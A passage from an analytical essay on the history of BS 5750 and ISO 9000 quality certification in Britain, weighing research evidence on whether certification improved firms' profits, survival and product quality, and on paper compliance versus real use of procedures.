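| 1990–91 | £13.3 million | 3,782 | £3,517 |

Over three years the government spent about £26 million on nearly 8,000 advisory projects, which also brought customers to the certifiers. In a survey, 95% of participating firms had a BS 5750 certificate, had applied for one or intended to apply. The scheme's own contractors ran the survey, and an intention to apply commits a firm to very little, but the figure still suggests that most firms saw the advice as preparation for a certificate.

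John Butcher, the minister in charge of the campaign, told MPs in Hansard (1987) that there was "no doubt that Britain's quality performance has improved as a result", but the only figure he gave was the number of firms contacted. *The UK Department of Trade and Industry National Quality Campaign* (1989), a study that the department funded, reports that the material reached senior managers and that most respondents found it useful. They believed it had made their organisations more aware of quality management, although few chief executives were actively involved. This is reasonable evidence that the publicity raised awareness, but it does not show that British products had fewer defects.

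Parliament's auditors, the National Audit Office, also examined the spending in a value-for-money report, *Department of Trade and Industry* (1990). Three years later an MP asked for an independent evaluation of the costs and benefits of BS 5750. Edward Leigh, a trade minister, replied that the government had no plans for one, because BS 5750 was a voluntary standard "drawn up by industry to meet its own requirements" (Hansard, 1993). This description was strange, because the standard came from defence procurement and his own department had spent ten years promoting it.

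### ISO 9000 and the accreditation of certifiers

Work on an international standard started after BS 5750 appeared in 1979, according to Lukey's *Quality Assurance*, a paper for acoustics engineers. ISO published the 9000 series in 1987. The series clearly descends from BS 5750, but the text changed somewhat more than teaching notes from the University of Pittsburgh suggest, which describe it as BS 5750 adopted almost without change. The 1987 edition of BS 5750 matches ISO 9001 exactly because Britain issued the international text under its old national number. That edition has 13 pages, according to a catalogue entry for BSI, while the first part of the 1979 original has eight.

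The 1987 edition was still written for contracts between two parties, and third-party certification grew up around it.

Certification to BS 5750 also separated the quality system from the product. Lukey explains that BSI's older Kitemark required a firm both to make a product that met a British Standard and to run a quality system that satisfied BS 5750. A BS 5750 certificate required only the quality system.

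Cockfield's 1982 proposals raised the possibility of official recognition for certifiers, perhaps with a national mark. This led to the National Accreditation Council for Certification Bodies, which began under BSI in the mid-1980s and was a predecessor of UKAS. For a time, BSI wrote the standard, sold certification against it and housed the body that checked other certifiers. By 1994 businesses had complained about BSI's "hybrid role" as standards writer and certifier, and BSI promised to separate its standards work more strongly from the rest of the organisation (Hansard, 1994).

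Accreditation was voluntary. In Hansard (1994), Michael Heseltine, who then ran the trade department, called it a commercial decision for the parties. But his department encouraged firms to choose accredited certifiers, and by then its register listed only those. Buyers could easily be confused. Hansard (1992) records an MP's concern about the standing of BSI's certification business in the computer industry, where it had offered both accredited and non-accredited certificates.

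Software firms also complained that auditors did not understand their work, so the department helped to set up TickIT, a scheme that qualified computing specialists as auditors of software quality systems. By July 1992 more than 35 auditors had qualified and more than 60 companies held certificates. The industry would not trust auditors applying the general standard until a specialist scheme was added to it, and auditors of AI companies face the same difficulty.

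Even trained auditors could interpret the same clause differently. For a master's thesis, *The Provision of Quality Awareness Programmes Amongst Companies & Organisations*, Trott (1994) sent companies and assessors questionnaires about the requirement that everyone in a certified organisation understand its quality policy. Individual assessors differed widely on what the requirement meant, so two firms could hold the same certificate after passing rather different tests. This was one of the vaguer clauses, and the result does not imply that auditors disagreed as much about calibration records.

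### Why firms paid

Suppliers bought certificates largely because their customers insisted. An MP complained that small firms felt they had to have BS 5750 because so many of the companies they supplied demanded it, and that it had sometimes become "a pointless and damaging exercise" (Hansard, 1994). According to a minister, BSI's committee on small businesses took a more favourable view, concluding that the principles suited small and large firms equally but that small firms had particular problems preparing for and obtaining certification (Hansard, 1994).

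Government departments disagreed about how hard to push suppliers to get certified. The Department of the Environment did not normally require a certificate from bidders, explaining that this let small firms compete (Hansard, 1993). The Ministry of Defence went much further. In September 1991 it began to accept third-party assessments to the ISO standards in place of its own assessments to the AQAPs, according to Barlow and colleagues. On 1 September 1993 it adopted the policy of "No Acceptable Certification—No Contract", which a minister described in Hansard (1993).

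The European single market had a similar effect abroad. European law gave approved quality systems a role in assessing some regulated products, but it did not require every exporter to hold an ISO 9001 certificate. The University of Pittsburgh notes attribute part of the standard's spread to a perception that companies needed it to trade with Europe. The American managers Beckerdite interviewed mostly feared losing European customers, which fits this explanation well. Such a belief can sustain itself, because each firm that buys a certificate as a precaution can then ask its own suppliers for one.

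A 1999 parliamentary motion, *British Standards Institution* (Gilroy, 1999), credited BSI with almost 40,000 client companies in 68 countries. That is more than four times the number of entries in the whole British register in 1988, although the motion was a tribute to BSI and did not separate ISO 9001 from BSI's other services. Worldwide, ISO 9001 now has more than a million users. These numbers measure how many companies found a certificate worth buying, not how many improved their products, because they also include firms that only wanted to stay on a customer's supplier list.

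### When the examiner was no longer the customer

Airwork Ltd, which maintained and modified aircraft, had held the ministry's AQAP-1 registration for years. In August 1992 it passed a reassessment against ISO 9001 and received a certificate for three more years. The next month it won a contract to modify Tornado F3 fighters at RAF St Athan in Wales. Airwork damaged the airframes (Hansard, 1993). Without repair, the damage would have shortened the aircraft's safe life and could have put flights at risk. The ministry ended the contract in May 1993. Sixteen aircraft needed replacement centre fuselages from surplus Tornados. The work cost about £20 million, of which Airwork's former owner paid £5 million in a settlement (Hansard, 1997).

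The ministry's own scheme had also approved Airwork, so private certification may not be to blame. The same quality assurance rules had applied to British Aerospace, which held the preceding contract. The schedule may have mattered more. According to Hansard (1993), Airwork had 45 working days for each aircraft and had asked for more time before the contract ended.

The Airwork case is better evidence about the limits of assessing a system in advance. An auditor who visited in August could not see how Airwork would treat aircraft it had not yet received. Somebody had to watch the work, but under the rules of the time the contractor was responsible for its own quality and the ministry carried out only "some limited" surveillance. It is unclear whether that surveillance picked up the problem, because the minister declined to discuss the reports while the ministry was pursuing its claim.

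Rhodri Morgan, a Welsh MP, also attacked the certificate itself. In *Mod Approval Procedure For Defence Contractors*, a motion signed by 39 MPs, Morgan (1994) alleged that Airwork's certifier, Bureau Veritas, had no accredited competence in aerospace. The motion does not prove this, but the general rules for certifiers would not have prevented it, because accreditation was voluntary. The ministry promised to review its quality assurance arrangements as part of its investigation. Its "no contract" policy took effect about three months after it dismissed Airwork, but would not have excluded the company, because Airwork had a certificate.

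The change benefited the ministry, which needed fewer staff, and suppliers, which could show one certificate to any customer who would accept it. It also let firms that the ministry would never have assessed get an outside examination, and gave buyers with no inspectors of their own a check they might otherwise have lacked. Suppliers now paid for assessments that had previously been done by staff on the buyer's payroll.

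In exchange, buyers accepted a weaker link between how well a supplier performed and how closely it was checked. Under Pattie's 1981 policy, the ministry could use its own experience of a contractor to decide when to reassess it, and could remove a poor performer from its list. A certifier does not use the parts its clients make, so it learns of a failure only if the client, a customer or a regulator reports one.

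Parliament also lost a way to question ministers about assessment. In 1986 an MP asked why BSI had stopped making unannounced visits to BS 5750 firms. Pattie, by then a minister in the trade department, neither confirmed nor denied that the visits had stopped (Hansard, 1986). He said assessment was "a fully commercial service" and questions about it should go to BSI. Five years earlier he had told the Commons how often the ministry's assessors would visit.

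The Ministry of Defence never relied on the certificate alone. A catalogue entry for the ministry describes its 1991 version of the standard as ISO 9001 with supplementary requirements. Barlow and colleagues explain that the ministry prefers suppliers with certified systems but does not place contracts to the ISO standards, because they do not cover everything it needs. It uses defence standards and AQAPs for the rest. A minister confirmed in Hansard (1994) that the ministry's contracts also let it send its own people into suppliers' and subcontractors' premises. A civilian buyer that accepted the same certificate had those protections only if it negotiated them and could pay for its own inspectors.

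## Whether ISO 9001 certification improved firms' results

In 1993 the British government declined to commission an independent evaluation of BS 5750, the British edition of ISO 9001. Academic researchers later studied the effects of certification, mostly using data on firms that certified during the 1990s. Certification might lead a firm to sell more, waste less, follow its procedures more closely or make better products. Researchers know most about sales and profits, because these appear in company accounts.

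### Better before they certified

In 1996 the certifier Lloyd's Register Quality Assurance published a survey in which certified companies had much better sales growth, profit margins and returns on capital than the average for their industry. Dick, Heras and Casadesús (2006), in *Attribution Testing*, describe it as the most quoted of the few studies that used objective measures of profitability, even though its statistics were poor. The survey compared what certified firms reported about themselves with government figures that measured different things, and Lloyd's Register had a commercial interest in a favourable result because it sold certification.

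Even with better figures, a survey taken at a single date could not separate the effect of certification from differences that existed before anyone certified. Suppose a region has equal numbers of well-run and badly run bolt makers. The well-run firms earn 16% a year on their assets, the badly run ones earn 8%, and certification changes nothing. If three-quarters of the well-run firms certify but only a quarter of the badly run ones do, certified firms will average 14% and uncertified firms 10%. This four-point gap is a selection effect, caused entirely by which firms chose to certify.

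Selection of this kind is likely because a well-run firm already has most of the procedures the auditor will ask for, and it has money to spare for the fees. To find out how much selection matters, researchers need firms' results from before certification as well as after.

Heras, Dick and Casadesús (2002), in *ISO 9000 registration's impact on sales and profitability*, compared the sales and returns on assets of certified and uncertified firms in the Basque Country from 1994 to 1998. The region had close to 20% of Spain's certificates but only about 6% of its economy. The study used a random sample of 400 certified firms, out of about 520, and another of 400 uncertified firms, all drawn from a database of company accounts. The certified firms did better, but there was no evidence that they had improved after certification. Heras and colleagues concluded that successful firms were more likely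 to seek certificates.

The period was rather short for judging whether certification improved results. A firm that certified in 1997 had only one full year of later results, and some improvements may take longer to appear. The uncertified firms were a random sample, so they could have differed from the certified ones in size or prospects.

However, two other studies that followed firms over time had similar results. Häversjö studied 800 Danish companies between 1989 and 1995. Heras and colleagues report that certified firms' returns on capital, relative to uncertified firms, averaged 24.3% before certification and 23.6% in the three years after it. In the United States, Wayhan and colleagues compared 48 certified firms with 48 uncertified ones. According to Dick and colleagues, the certified firms had better returns both before and after certification, with no significant gain. With only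 48 firms in each group, Wayhan and colleagues could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Most of the literature cannot address the problem. Dick and colleagues narrowed about 2,000 search results to 30 studies that measured benefits. They required studies to meet standards for sample size and statistics, but made an exception for three early commercial surveys. In 27 of the 30, the design could show only a correlation between certification and good performance. The reviewers had also carried out the Basque study, so they had a stake in the argument, but anyone can check the designs of the studies they reviewed. They left out papers covering firms that registered after 2000, so their review provides little evidence about later editions of ISO 9001.

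*A triple analysis of ISO 9000 effects on company performance* used data from 713 companies to compare certified firms with uncertified ones and to follow results over time. It reports that certification can lower profitability, which is quite possible where a firm pays for audits and paperwork that neither its customers nor its managers use.

### Holding steady while similar firms declined

The main evidence that certification raised profits comes from *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005). Corbett and colleagues linked a register of American certificates to the accounts of 7,238 publicly traded manufacturers, of which 1,103 obtained at least one certificate between 1990 and 1997. Removing firms with missing data, firms without a suitable match and a few extreme cases left 554 certified firms.

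Corbett and colleagues matched each of the 554 certified firms with an uncertified firm in the same industry. In the main comparison, the match's return on assets had to be within 10% of the certified firm's, and its assets had to be between half and twice as large. Return on assets here means operating income before depreciation, divided by assets. They chose matches using results from two years before certification because preparation usually takes 6 to 18 months, so most firms had not yet started.

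They then subtracted the match's change in performance from the certified firm's change. Suppose a bolt maker and its match both earn 15.7% on their assets. Five years later, the bolt maker earns 16% and its match earns 12.7%. The bolt maker's return rose 0.3 points while its match's fell 3 points, so the bolt maker's measured gain is 3.3 points. The calculation assumes that without certification, the bolt maker's return would have fallen as much as its match's did.

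By this measure, certified firms were on average 3.9 percentage points ahead three years after certification, a gain of about a quarter on their starting average return of 15.7%. A few firms did extremely well, which raised the average above the median of 2.6 points. Corbett and colleagues repeated the calculation with other ways of choosing the uncertified firms, and the table gives the average gain for each, in percentage points.

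| Matched within the industry on | Single closest firm | Group of similar firms |
|---|---|---|
| Profitability and size | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Profitability only | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Size only | 5.8 | 2.3 |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of the six gains, but the largest is nearly four times the smallest, so the statistical tests for any one comparison greatly understate the true uncertainty.

The matching itself may have distorted the results. Certified firms were already unusually profitable, so their matches had to be firms having a good year. Some of those matches had probably been lucky, and their profits would have fallen back anyway. Corbett and colleagues looked for this by checking the year before the match. They found signs of it when they matched on profitability alone, which may be why the gains in that comparison are so large, but not when they also matched on size.

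Matching on size alone avoids this problem, but it can match certified firms with others that were already falling behind them. When Corbett and colleagues used groups of firms of similar size, the certified firms had already gained 0.85 points on the others in the year before the match. Their lead grew by only another 2.3 points over the next five years, which may just have continued the earlier trend. This would not explain the 5.8-point gain in the comparison with single firms of similar size, where the earlier gain was about half a point. Corbett and colleagues concluded that earlier trends were too small and inconsistent to account for the whole result, which seems fair for the six comparisons taken together.

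The headline figure of 3.9 points probably overstates the gain for a typical certified firm, because it covers only the 147 firms that still had data three years after the year of certification, and those firms had done better from early on. In the main comparison, firms gained an average of 0.6 points in the year before the certificate and 1.5 points in the year they received it, so the average gain for all 554 firms was about 2 points by the end of that year. Later yearly changes were small and went in both directions, so they don't explain the higher figure.

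The firms with longer records had mostly certified earlier, because the data ended in 1997. The published averages imply that firms with at least two years of results after certification were about 2.8 points ahead of their matches at the one-year mark. Firms with only one year of results, most of which would have certified in 1996, were about 0.4 points ahead. The gap is much smaller when firms are compared with groups of similar firms, at 3.2 points for those with longer records and 2.4 for the rest. Early certifiers seem to have gained more than late ones, but how much more is unclear, and some firms may have short records for another reason, such as a takeover.

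Corbett and colleagues' own findings explain most of the conflict between these gains and the Basque and Danish results. In many cases, the certified firms' returns rose only slightly above their starting level, while those of comparable uncertified firms fell substantially. A researcher who looks only for a rise after certification will therefore find little. The disagreement is largely about how the certified firms would have done without certification. If highly profitable firms tend to become less profitable over time, staying level suggests that certification helped, but if these firms had lasting advantages, such as a patent or an excellent workforce, they would have stayed level anyway.

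Even if the gain is real, certification may not have caused it. A new factory manager might decide in the same month to seek certification and to replace a worn-out plating line, and matching firms on past profits would not reveal that. Corbett and colleagues concede that, given the size of the effect, factors other than certification probably contributed. They suggest that certification may trigger improvement in firms that already have the potential for it, and that firms without it may gain little.

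Certificates also usually cover individual sites, while profits are reported for whole companies, and the study counts a company as certified from the date of its first certificate. Corbett and colleagues argue that this makes their test conservative, because one factory's improvement would be diluted in the company's total. That is true, but the dilution also makes a large company-wide gain harder to attribute to one factory's certificate. Changes in how the company was run would be a more plausible explanation.

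### Survival, jobs and injuries

Corbett and colleagues studied publicly traded companies, most of which are much larger than the average bolt maker. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) examined nearly 1,000 companies in California, including many small ones, and studied outcomes for employees as well as owners. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment, payroll and average annual earnings grew faster.

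The matching was more elaborate than in the study of American manufacturers. Only about 0.6% of the firms in the data adopted the standard in any one year. Levine and Toffel estimated each firm's probability of doing so from its sales, payroll, number of employees, wages, injuries, industry, region and the riskiness of its jobs. They then paired each adopter with a non-adopter that had a similar probability. This method, called propensity-score matching, lets researchers account for many characteristics without finding pairs of firms that match on every one.

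The matching mostly worked well. According to Levine and Toffel's online appendix, sales had previously grown by about 21% among the 471 adopters used to study growth and by about 20% among their matches. Employment had grown by about 15% and 12%, respectively. The adopters' later growth was therefore not just a continuation of a visible lead. The growth figures cover only surviving firms, but this probably does not favor the adopters either. More of the uncertified firms had closed, and if those were the weaker ones, the adopters were being compared with a stronger group.

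The survival result is suspiciously large. In one of Levine and Toffel's models, an adopter's risk of closing at any given time was about one-twentieth of its match's. The absolute difference was more modest, because most firms in both groups survived. In a simpler model of 1,244 firms, adopters were about 4.5 percentage points more likely to survive. When Levine and Toffel compared firms only within their pairs, they could use just 94 firms (47 pairs), because pairs in which both firms survived provide no evidence about which kind of firm is more likely to close.

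A certificate could plausibly help a firm survive, for example by saving a contract with a large customer. But firms about to fail are also unlikely to spend money on a certificate. Levine and Toffel checked for this with credit data from the year of the match, when adopters averaged 2.48 on a four-point scale of creditworthiness and their matches averaged 2.49.

This is good evidence that the uncertified firms were not already in financial trouble, but it doesn't show what their owners were planning. The owner of a small workshop who expects to retire next year, or who has just heard that the main customer is leaving, may still pay every bill on time but has little reason to spend months preparing for an audit. Such expectations probably explain some of the gap in survival, and the gap is large enough that their contribution could be substantial.

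The result for injuries is weaker. Levine and Toffel found that injury rates declined slightly among adopters, but total injury costs did not. Before adoption, the number of injuries had risen by about 16% and injury costs by about 25% among adopters, while both had fallen by about 4% among their matches. Injuries are rare in a small firm, so an unusually bad period is often followed by a more ordinary one, and we might expect a slight decline after a rise even without certification. These were also injuries to workers, which don't measure whether the products were safe.

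### Selling more without making anything better

A certified firm can grow even if certification does not improve its products, because buyers who cannot observe a supplier's quality may take the certificate as a sign of it. Economists call this signalling. A firm shows a quality that buyers cannot see by doing something that weaker firms find more costly. If better firms are more likely to get certified, the certificate can help buyers find them even if the audit changes nothing in the factory. The same selection effect misleads researchers who try to measure what certification does.

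It matters that certification costs some firms more than others. Dick and colleagues cite a Singapore estimate of about $445 per employee to implement the standard and about $120 per employee to maintain it. At that rate, a bolt maker with 100 employees would spend about $44,500 on implementation. If the firm already calibrates its hardness testers and keeps its furnace records, it should be able to spend less. A firm that does neither will have to build the whole system, unless it can find a cheap way to satisfy the auditor.

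Suppose that half of all bolt makers are good and half are weak, and that a buyer has no other information. If 80% of the good firms and 40% of the weak ones are certified, 100 of each would include 80 good and 40 weak certificate holders. A certified firm would therefore have an 80 in 120, or 67%, chance of being good. If certification became almost universal, with 95% of good firms and 90% of weak ones certified, that chance would fall to 95 in 185, or 51%, barely above the 50% chance for a firm picked at random.

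| Good firms that certify | Weak firms that certify | Chance that a certified firm is good | Chance that an uncertified firm is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

The last row shows that a certificate can become more common without becoming less informative. If nearly all good firms certify but few weak ones manage to, the certificate is more informative than it was when fewer good firms had it. How informative it is depends on the ratio of the good firms' certification rate to the weak firms' rate. That ratio falls when weak firms can pass as easily as good ones, perhaps because consultants sell ready-made manuals or auditors are lenient.

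The final column helps to explain why firms might keep paying for a certificate from which buyers learn almost nothing. In the second row, holding a certificate raises a buyer's estimate of a firm only from 50% to 51%, but giving it up lowers the estimate to 33%. A good firm will therefore keep its certificate to avoid being taken for one of the few that could not get one. Corbett and colleagues reach a similar view from their profit figures, describing ISO 9000 as a standard that helps firms stay in the market rather than win orders.

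Some evidence suggests that signalling happened in practice. Corbett and colleagues cite Terlaak and King, who treated certification as a signal and found a pattern of sales growth that partly fitted this explanation. They also cite Docking and Dowen, who found that share prices rose when small American firms announced their first certificate but did not respond when larger firms did, as we would expect if investors already knew a good deal about the larger firms. The Danish companies also fit the explanation, since their sales grew faster for four years after certification although their returns did not improve.

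In Corbett and colleagues' own sample, the faster sales growth was fairly brief. Certified firms' sales grew an average of 3.7 percentage points faster than their matches' sales in the year of certification and 4.9 points faster the next year. The difference fell to 0.6 points the year after that, but rose again in the third year after certification among the few firms with data. Certified firms' assets also grew faster, so they did not end up with more sales per dollar of assets.

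Certification may also have become cheaper. In *Has ISO 9000 lost some of its lustre?*, Casadesús and Karapetrovic (2005) surveyed certified companies twice and found that the costs of implementing and maintaining the standard had fallen substantially in four years. They also concluded that the standards provided limited concrete benefits over time. If costs fall most for weak firms, the certificate becomes less informative about a firm's quality.

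### Lower costs or higher prices

If certification improves how a factory works, it should reduce waste. A factory that prevents a bad batch of bolts, or catches it early, saves steel, furnace time and labour. Corbett and colleagues measured this by dividing each firm's cost of goods sold by its sales. The ratio started at about 63% for certified firms and, three years after certification, had fallen by an average of 3.3 percentage points relative to the matched firms. Corbett and colleagues therefore attribute most of the rise in profits to productivity.

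But the ratio also falls if a firm charges more for the same bolts. If bolts that cost $63 to make sell for $100, the ratio is 63%. If the price rises to $105.50 and nothing else changes, the ratio drops to just under 60%, which is about as large as the measured improvement. Corbett and colleagues suggest that certification may help firms resist pressure on prices. A 5.5% price increase is large for a supplier of ordinary parts, so higher prices are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Still, the ratio alone can't show how much of it came from better production and how much from a better reputation that let firms charge more.

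The timing of the improvement is some evidence that writing down procedures and checking them saved money, as supporters of the standard had argued. Customers cannot respond to a certificate that a firm does not yet have, so any improvement during the preparations is more likely to come from inside the factory. In the year before certification, the median certified firm's ratio had already fallen by about 0.4 points relative to its match. This was a small part of the eventual change, and the average change for that year was not clearly different from zero.

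Surveys of managers also report lower costs more consistently than any other benefit. Dick (2005), in *Management Standards Adoption and Business Performance*, counted the findings in 20 studies. Several found benefits only under a certain condition, usually that the firm sought certification to improve its own work and not merely to satisfy customers. Dick therefore counted those studies' results twice, once for firms that met the condition and once for firms that did not.

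| Benefit | Studies reporting it where the condition was met | Studies reporting it where it was absent or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste or lower costs | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Higher sales or market share | 8 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Better products or services | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

These counts weight small and large surveys equally and do not measure the size of any benefit. Most of the studies also relied on what managers said about their own firms. Managers have a reason to remember certification as worthwhile if they chose to spend $44,500 on it, and to complain if a customer forced them into it. That alone could produce some of the difference between the two columns.

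### Following procedures, and making better products

Certification ought to have its clearest effect on whether people follow the firm's procedures. Financial results are a poor measure of this, because a factory could follow every instruction and still lose money, or ignore half of them and make money in a year when demand is high.

The F-35 auditors examined procedures directly, but they had no uncertified plants for comparison. Dick describes earlier research, in which he took part, on whether certified organisations put more emphasis on quality. This evidence is less direct, because a manager's emphasis on quality doesn't show how a furnace operator works. Among large manufacturers, the association with certification was weak and limited to internal matters such as getting work right first time. It was much stronger among large service organisations, perhaps because manufacturers already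 had quality controls, while many service firms were writing down their procedures for the first time.

Pollution is another indirect measure. King and Lenox found some evidence that firms with ISO 9000 certificates had better environmental performance, and Corbett and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard affects what happens in production. The reasoning is sensible, because a plant that controls its processes closely should spill and scrap less. ISO 9000 also does not specifically cover pollution, so firms had no need to reduce it to satisfy an auditor. But the same selection problem applies, because well-run plants may have been both cleaner and more likely to certify.

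In their review, Dick and colleagues call the research evidence for better product quality "particularly weak" and consider the evidence for lower costs and higher sales stronger. If certification increased sales mainly by improving products, we would expect the evidence for better products to be at least as strong. Dick infers that many of the extra sales came from opportunities the certificate itself opened up.

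Company accounts are a poor measure of product quality. If a bolt fails inspection at the factory, the maker pays for the scrap. If it passes and then snaps in an undercarriage two years later, the airline and its passengers bear most of the harm, and the maker's accounts may show nothing unless someone claims compensation. Studies that relied on firms' accounts could therefore miss the failures that matter most to a buyer. To tell whether certification reduced these failures, researchers would need failure rates for the same factories before and after certification, and for similar factories that never certified.

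Surveys covering product quality have produced mixed results. Sun studied 363 Norwegian firms and found that certification was associated with fewer product defects, fewer customer complaints and lower costs for rework and warranties. Researchers also found improvements in product quality in Singapore. These outcomes matter to buyers and deserve some weight, but a survey taken at one date cannot show that certification caused them. Prabhu and colleagues found fewer defects and greater productivity among certified firms, but no gains in reliability or customer satisfaction.

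## How certified firms use the standard: working practice or paperwork

Some certified firms follow their written procedures in daily work, while others keep them in a binder for the auditor. The second practice is paper compliance, and on the factory floor it can look like the drill holes that nobody counted at BAE. An average over certified firms combines both groups, so if paper compliance is common, we would expect small or mixed average effects even if the standard works well wherever people use it.

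### Why a firm would keep its procedures apart from its work

Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) offered a general explanation ten years before ISO 9000 appeared. It distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, positions, programmes and written rules) from what its members do each day. Most theorists assumed that organisations adopt formal structures to coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan added that some structures become so widely accepted that an organisation without them looks negligent or out of date. Adopting them brings legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the work becomes more efficient.

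General rules often fit particular jobs badly, as when a government curriculum doesn't suit the pupils in the room. Enforcing every rule would make an organisation less efficient, but it would lose its legitimacy if it openly dropped them. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations get around this by "decoupling", which means keeping the formal structure in place for outsiders while letting staff settle practical matters informally. Managers then have a reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between the formal structure and the actual work. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies often go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is easier than checking them.

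Decoupling need not be cynical. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff in such organisations often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and they took no position on whether decoupling makes organisations less effective overall. They supported their theory with illustrations, one of which is that a large defence contractor may be paid for following agreed procedures even if its product is ineffective. They suggested ways to test the theory but did not test it themselves.

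The theory also implies that decoupling should be easier where outsiders cannot judge the product. It is much harder for them to inspect what a school has done for its graduates than to inspect a car. Similarly, a bolt maker can much more easily pretend to have baked its bolts after plating than misstate their diameter, which any customer can measure. Buyers ask for a certificate because of properties they cannot see, and those are the properties for which a firm can most easily keep good records while working poorly.

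The Audit Society (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors can rarely judge the quality of teaching or surgery directly, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling it. The organisation responds by producing records they can examine, such as written objectives, signed forms and minutes of reviews, and people may eventually treat good records as if they were good performance.

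Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. A small quality office may satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Or the audit may change the work itself, so that staff put effort into being auditable instead of into the job, which Power called "colonisation". His argument makes both outcomes plausible, but we need evidence from certified firms to know how often either happens.

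### One bad batch in two factories

Suppose two certified bolt makers have the same written procedure for corrective action, and each hears from a customer that three bolts snapped two days after fitting. The procedure requires each firm to record the failure, isolate the affected bolts, find the cause, remove it, and check later that the remedy worked.

At the first factory, a quality engineer uses the batch number to find the plating and furnace records. The factory requires bolts to go into the furnace within four hours of plating. This batch waited eleven hours because a larger order was occupying the furnace on a Friday afternoon. The engineer looks for other batches that waited too long, finds two, and asks the customers who received those bolts not to use them. Reminding the furnace operator of the rule would be useless, because no furnace was free. The factory therefore changes its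 schedule so that nobody plates bolts without a furnace slot, and it rewrites the written instruction. Three months later, the engineer checks the records again and finds no late batches.

At the second factory, a supervisor sends the customer replacement bolts and production continues. Six weeks later, a few days before the surveillance audit, the quality manager fills in the form from memory. The manager records the cause as "operator error" and the action as "operator retrained", and attaches a signed attendance sheet. On the next busy Friday, another batch waits eleven hours.

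Both files are complete, and the second may well be tidier. An auditor who checks only that every box has an entry will accept both. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to notice that the second factory completes most of its forms just before audits, or that the same defect keeps recurring with the same explanation. Asking the furnace operator about the broken bolts would also help. These checks take time, and the auditor must be willing to press a paying client.

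### What people in certified firms report

Firms have good reason to tell a visitor that they use the standard in their daily work. Boiral (2003), in *ISO 9000*, reduced this bias by holding almost 50 interviews about the standard away from the interviewees' workplaces. He sorted people into "quality enthusiasts", "ceremonial integrators" and "dissidents". Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts the ceremonial integrators, but the enthusiasts and dissidents count against a simple version of it, in which everyone in the organisation quietly keeps up appearances.

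We cannot tell from fifty interviews how common each attitude is among certified firms. The categories also describe people, and one factory may employ all three kinds. If the furnace operator is an enthusiast and the production manager a dissident, the operator may keep excellent records that the manager ignores when planning the week.

In a 2012 article, Boiral compared ISO certificates to school degrees. A student who wants a degree mainly for its value to employers can cram for the exam and forget most of the material afterwards. A firm that needs a certificate to keep a customer can prepare for its audit in the same way. The comparison helps explain how firms that comply only on paper can pass a competent audit, since they may really be in good order on the day. Last-minute preparation still has some value, though. Many students learn something while cramming, and a firm that calibrates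 all its hardness testers the week before an audit will have accurate testers for a while.

The best measurements of daily use come from a much larger survey by Naveh, Meilich and Marcus (2006), reported in *The effects of administrative innovation implementation on performance*. They contacted all the ISO 9000-registered sites in North America, which then held 4,233 registrations, and received answers from 1,150 sites at 885 companies. Three-quarters of the sites were in manufacturing. At each site, the manager responsible for the ISO system answered five questions on a five-point scale. Two asked how far people used the documents in daily practice and how far the system had become routine. The other three, which counted against the site's score, asked how far people ignored the system, found it an unnecessary burden, and left preparations for external audits to the last minute.

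The average score for daily use was about 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly a fifth of the sites scored below the midpoint of 3. The sites had held their certificates for more than three years on average, and according to Naveh and colleagues, auditors visited certified organisations twice a year. So a site could apparently keep its certificate while making rather little use of the standard. The true share of low-use sites may be higher, because the managers were rating systems they ran themselves.

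### Too little use, and perhaps too much

Naveh and colleagues then compared daily use of the standard with results. The managers rated how much the standard had improved defect rates, quality costs, productivity, on-time delivery and customer satisfaction. For 304 publicly traded companies, the researchers also used company accounts to measure changes in sales, gross margins and profits from two years before registration to two years after.

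Results were best at sites with fairly high use of the standard, and worse at sites with very low or very high use. A rough calculation from the published coefficients, assuming they apply to standardised scores, puts the peak in managers' ratings of improvement at a daily-use score of about 4.2. Using the standard too little seems far more harmful than using it too much, since a site scoring 2 would report improvement about 1.4 standard deviations below the average site, while a site scoring the maximum of 5 would be only about 0.1 below.

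Some organisations adopt too many procedures. Naveh and colleagues describe a well-known international corporation, under the pseudonym GCI Secor, where the team installing ISO 9000 was "swimming in processes". A year after certification, the staff concluded that they had written far too many documents and that employees were becoming paralysed. This closely resembles Power's colonisation. Naveh and colleagues also cite a study of hospitals in which excessive safety procedures made care less safe by interrupting the staff's daily work.

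The survey is a poor test of this problem, however, because a site could score 5 only if its manager reported that the system was not an unnecessary burden at all. GCI Secor's staff would very likely have disagreed, so the highest scorers were probably not the sites with too much paperwork. The fall at the top of the scale is also less certain in the company accounts. Once the researchers allowed the effect of daily use to depend on how much a site learned from the standard, the estimate of the curve was less than twice its standard error for every outcome among the public companies.

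The results on learning are more useful. Naveh and colleagues asked whether sites had changed their systems and updated their documents since registration, and whether they had used the standard as a starting point for other improvements. Daily use was associated with better results at sites that did more of both. The table extends the rough calculation to show the level of daily use at which predicted operational improvement is greatest.

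| Site's scores for revising its system and for finding further improvements | Best score for daily use, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation below average | 3.2 |
| Both average | 4.3 |
| Both one standard deviation above average | 5 (the top of the scale) |

At sites that rarely revised anything, following the procedures more closely stopped helping beyond about the middle of the scale. In the bolt factory, for example, if the written schedule sends bolts to a full furnace every Friday, workers who follow it will produce a bad batch every Friday. Corrective action is supposed to change the schedule, so a firm that files corrective-action forms without changing anything also gains less from following its other procedures.

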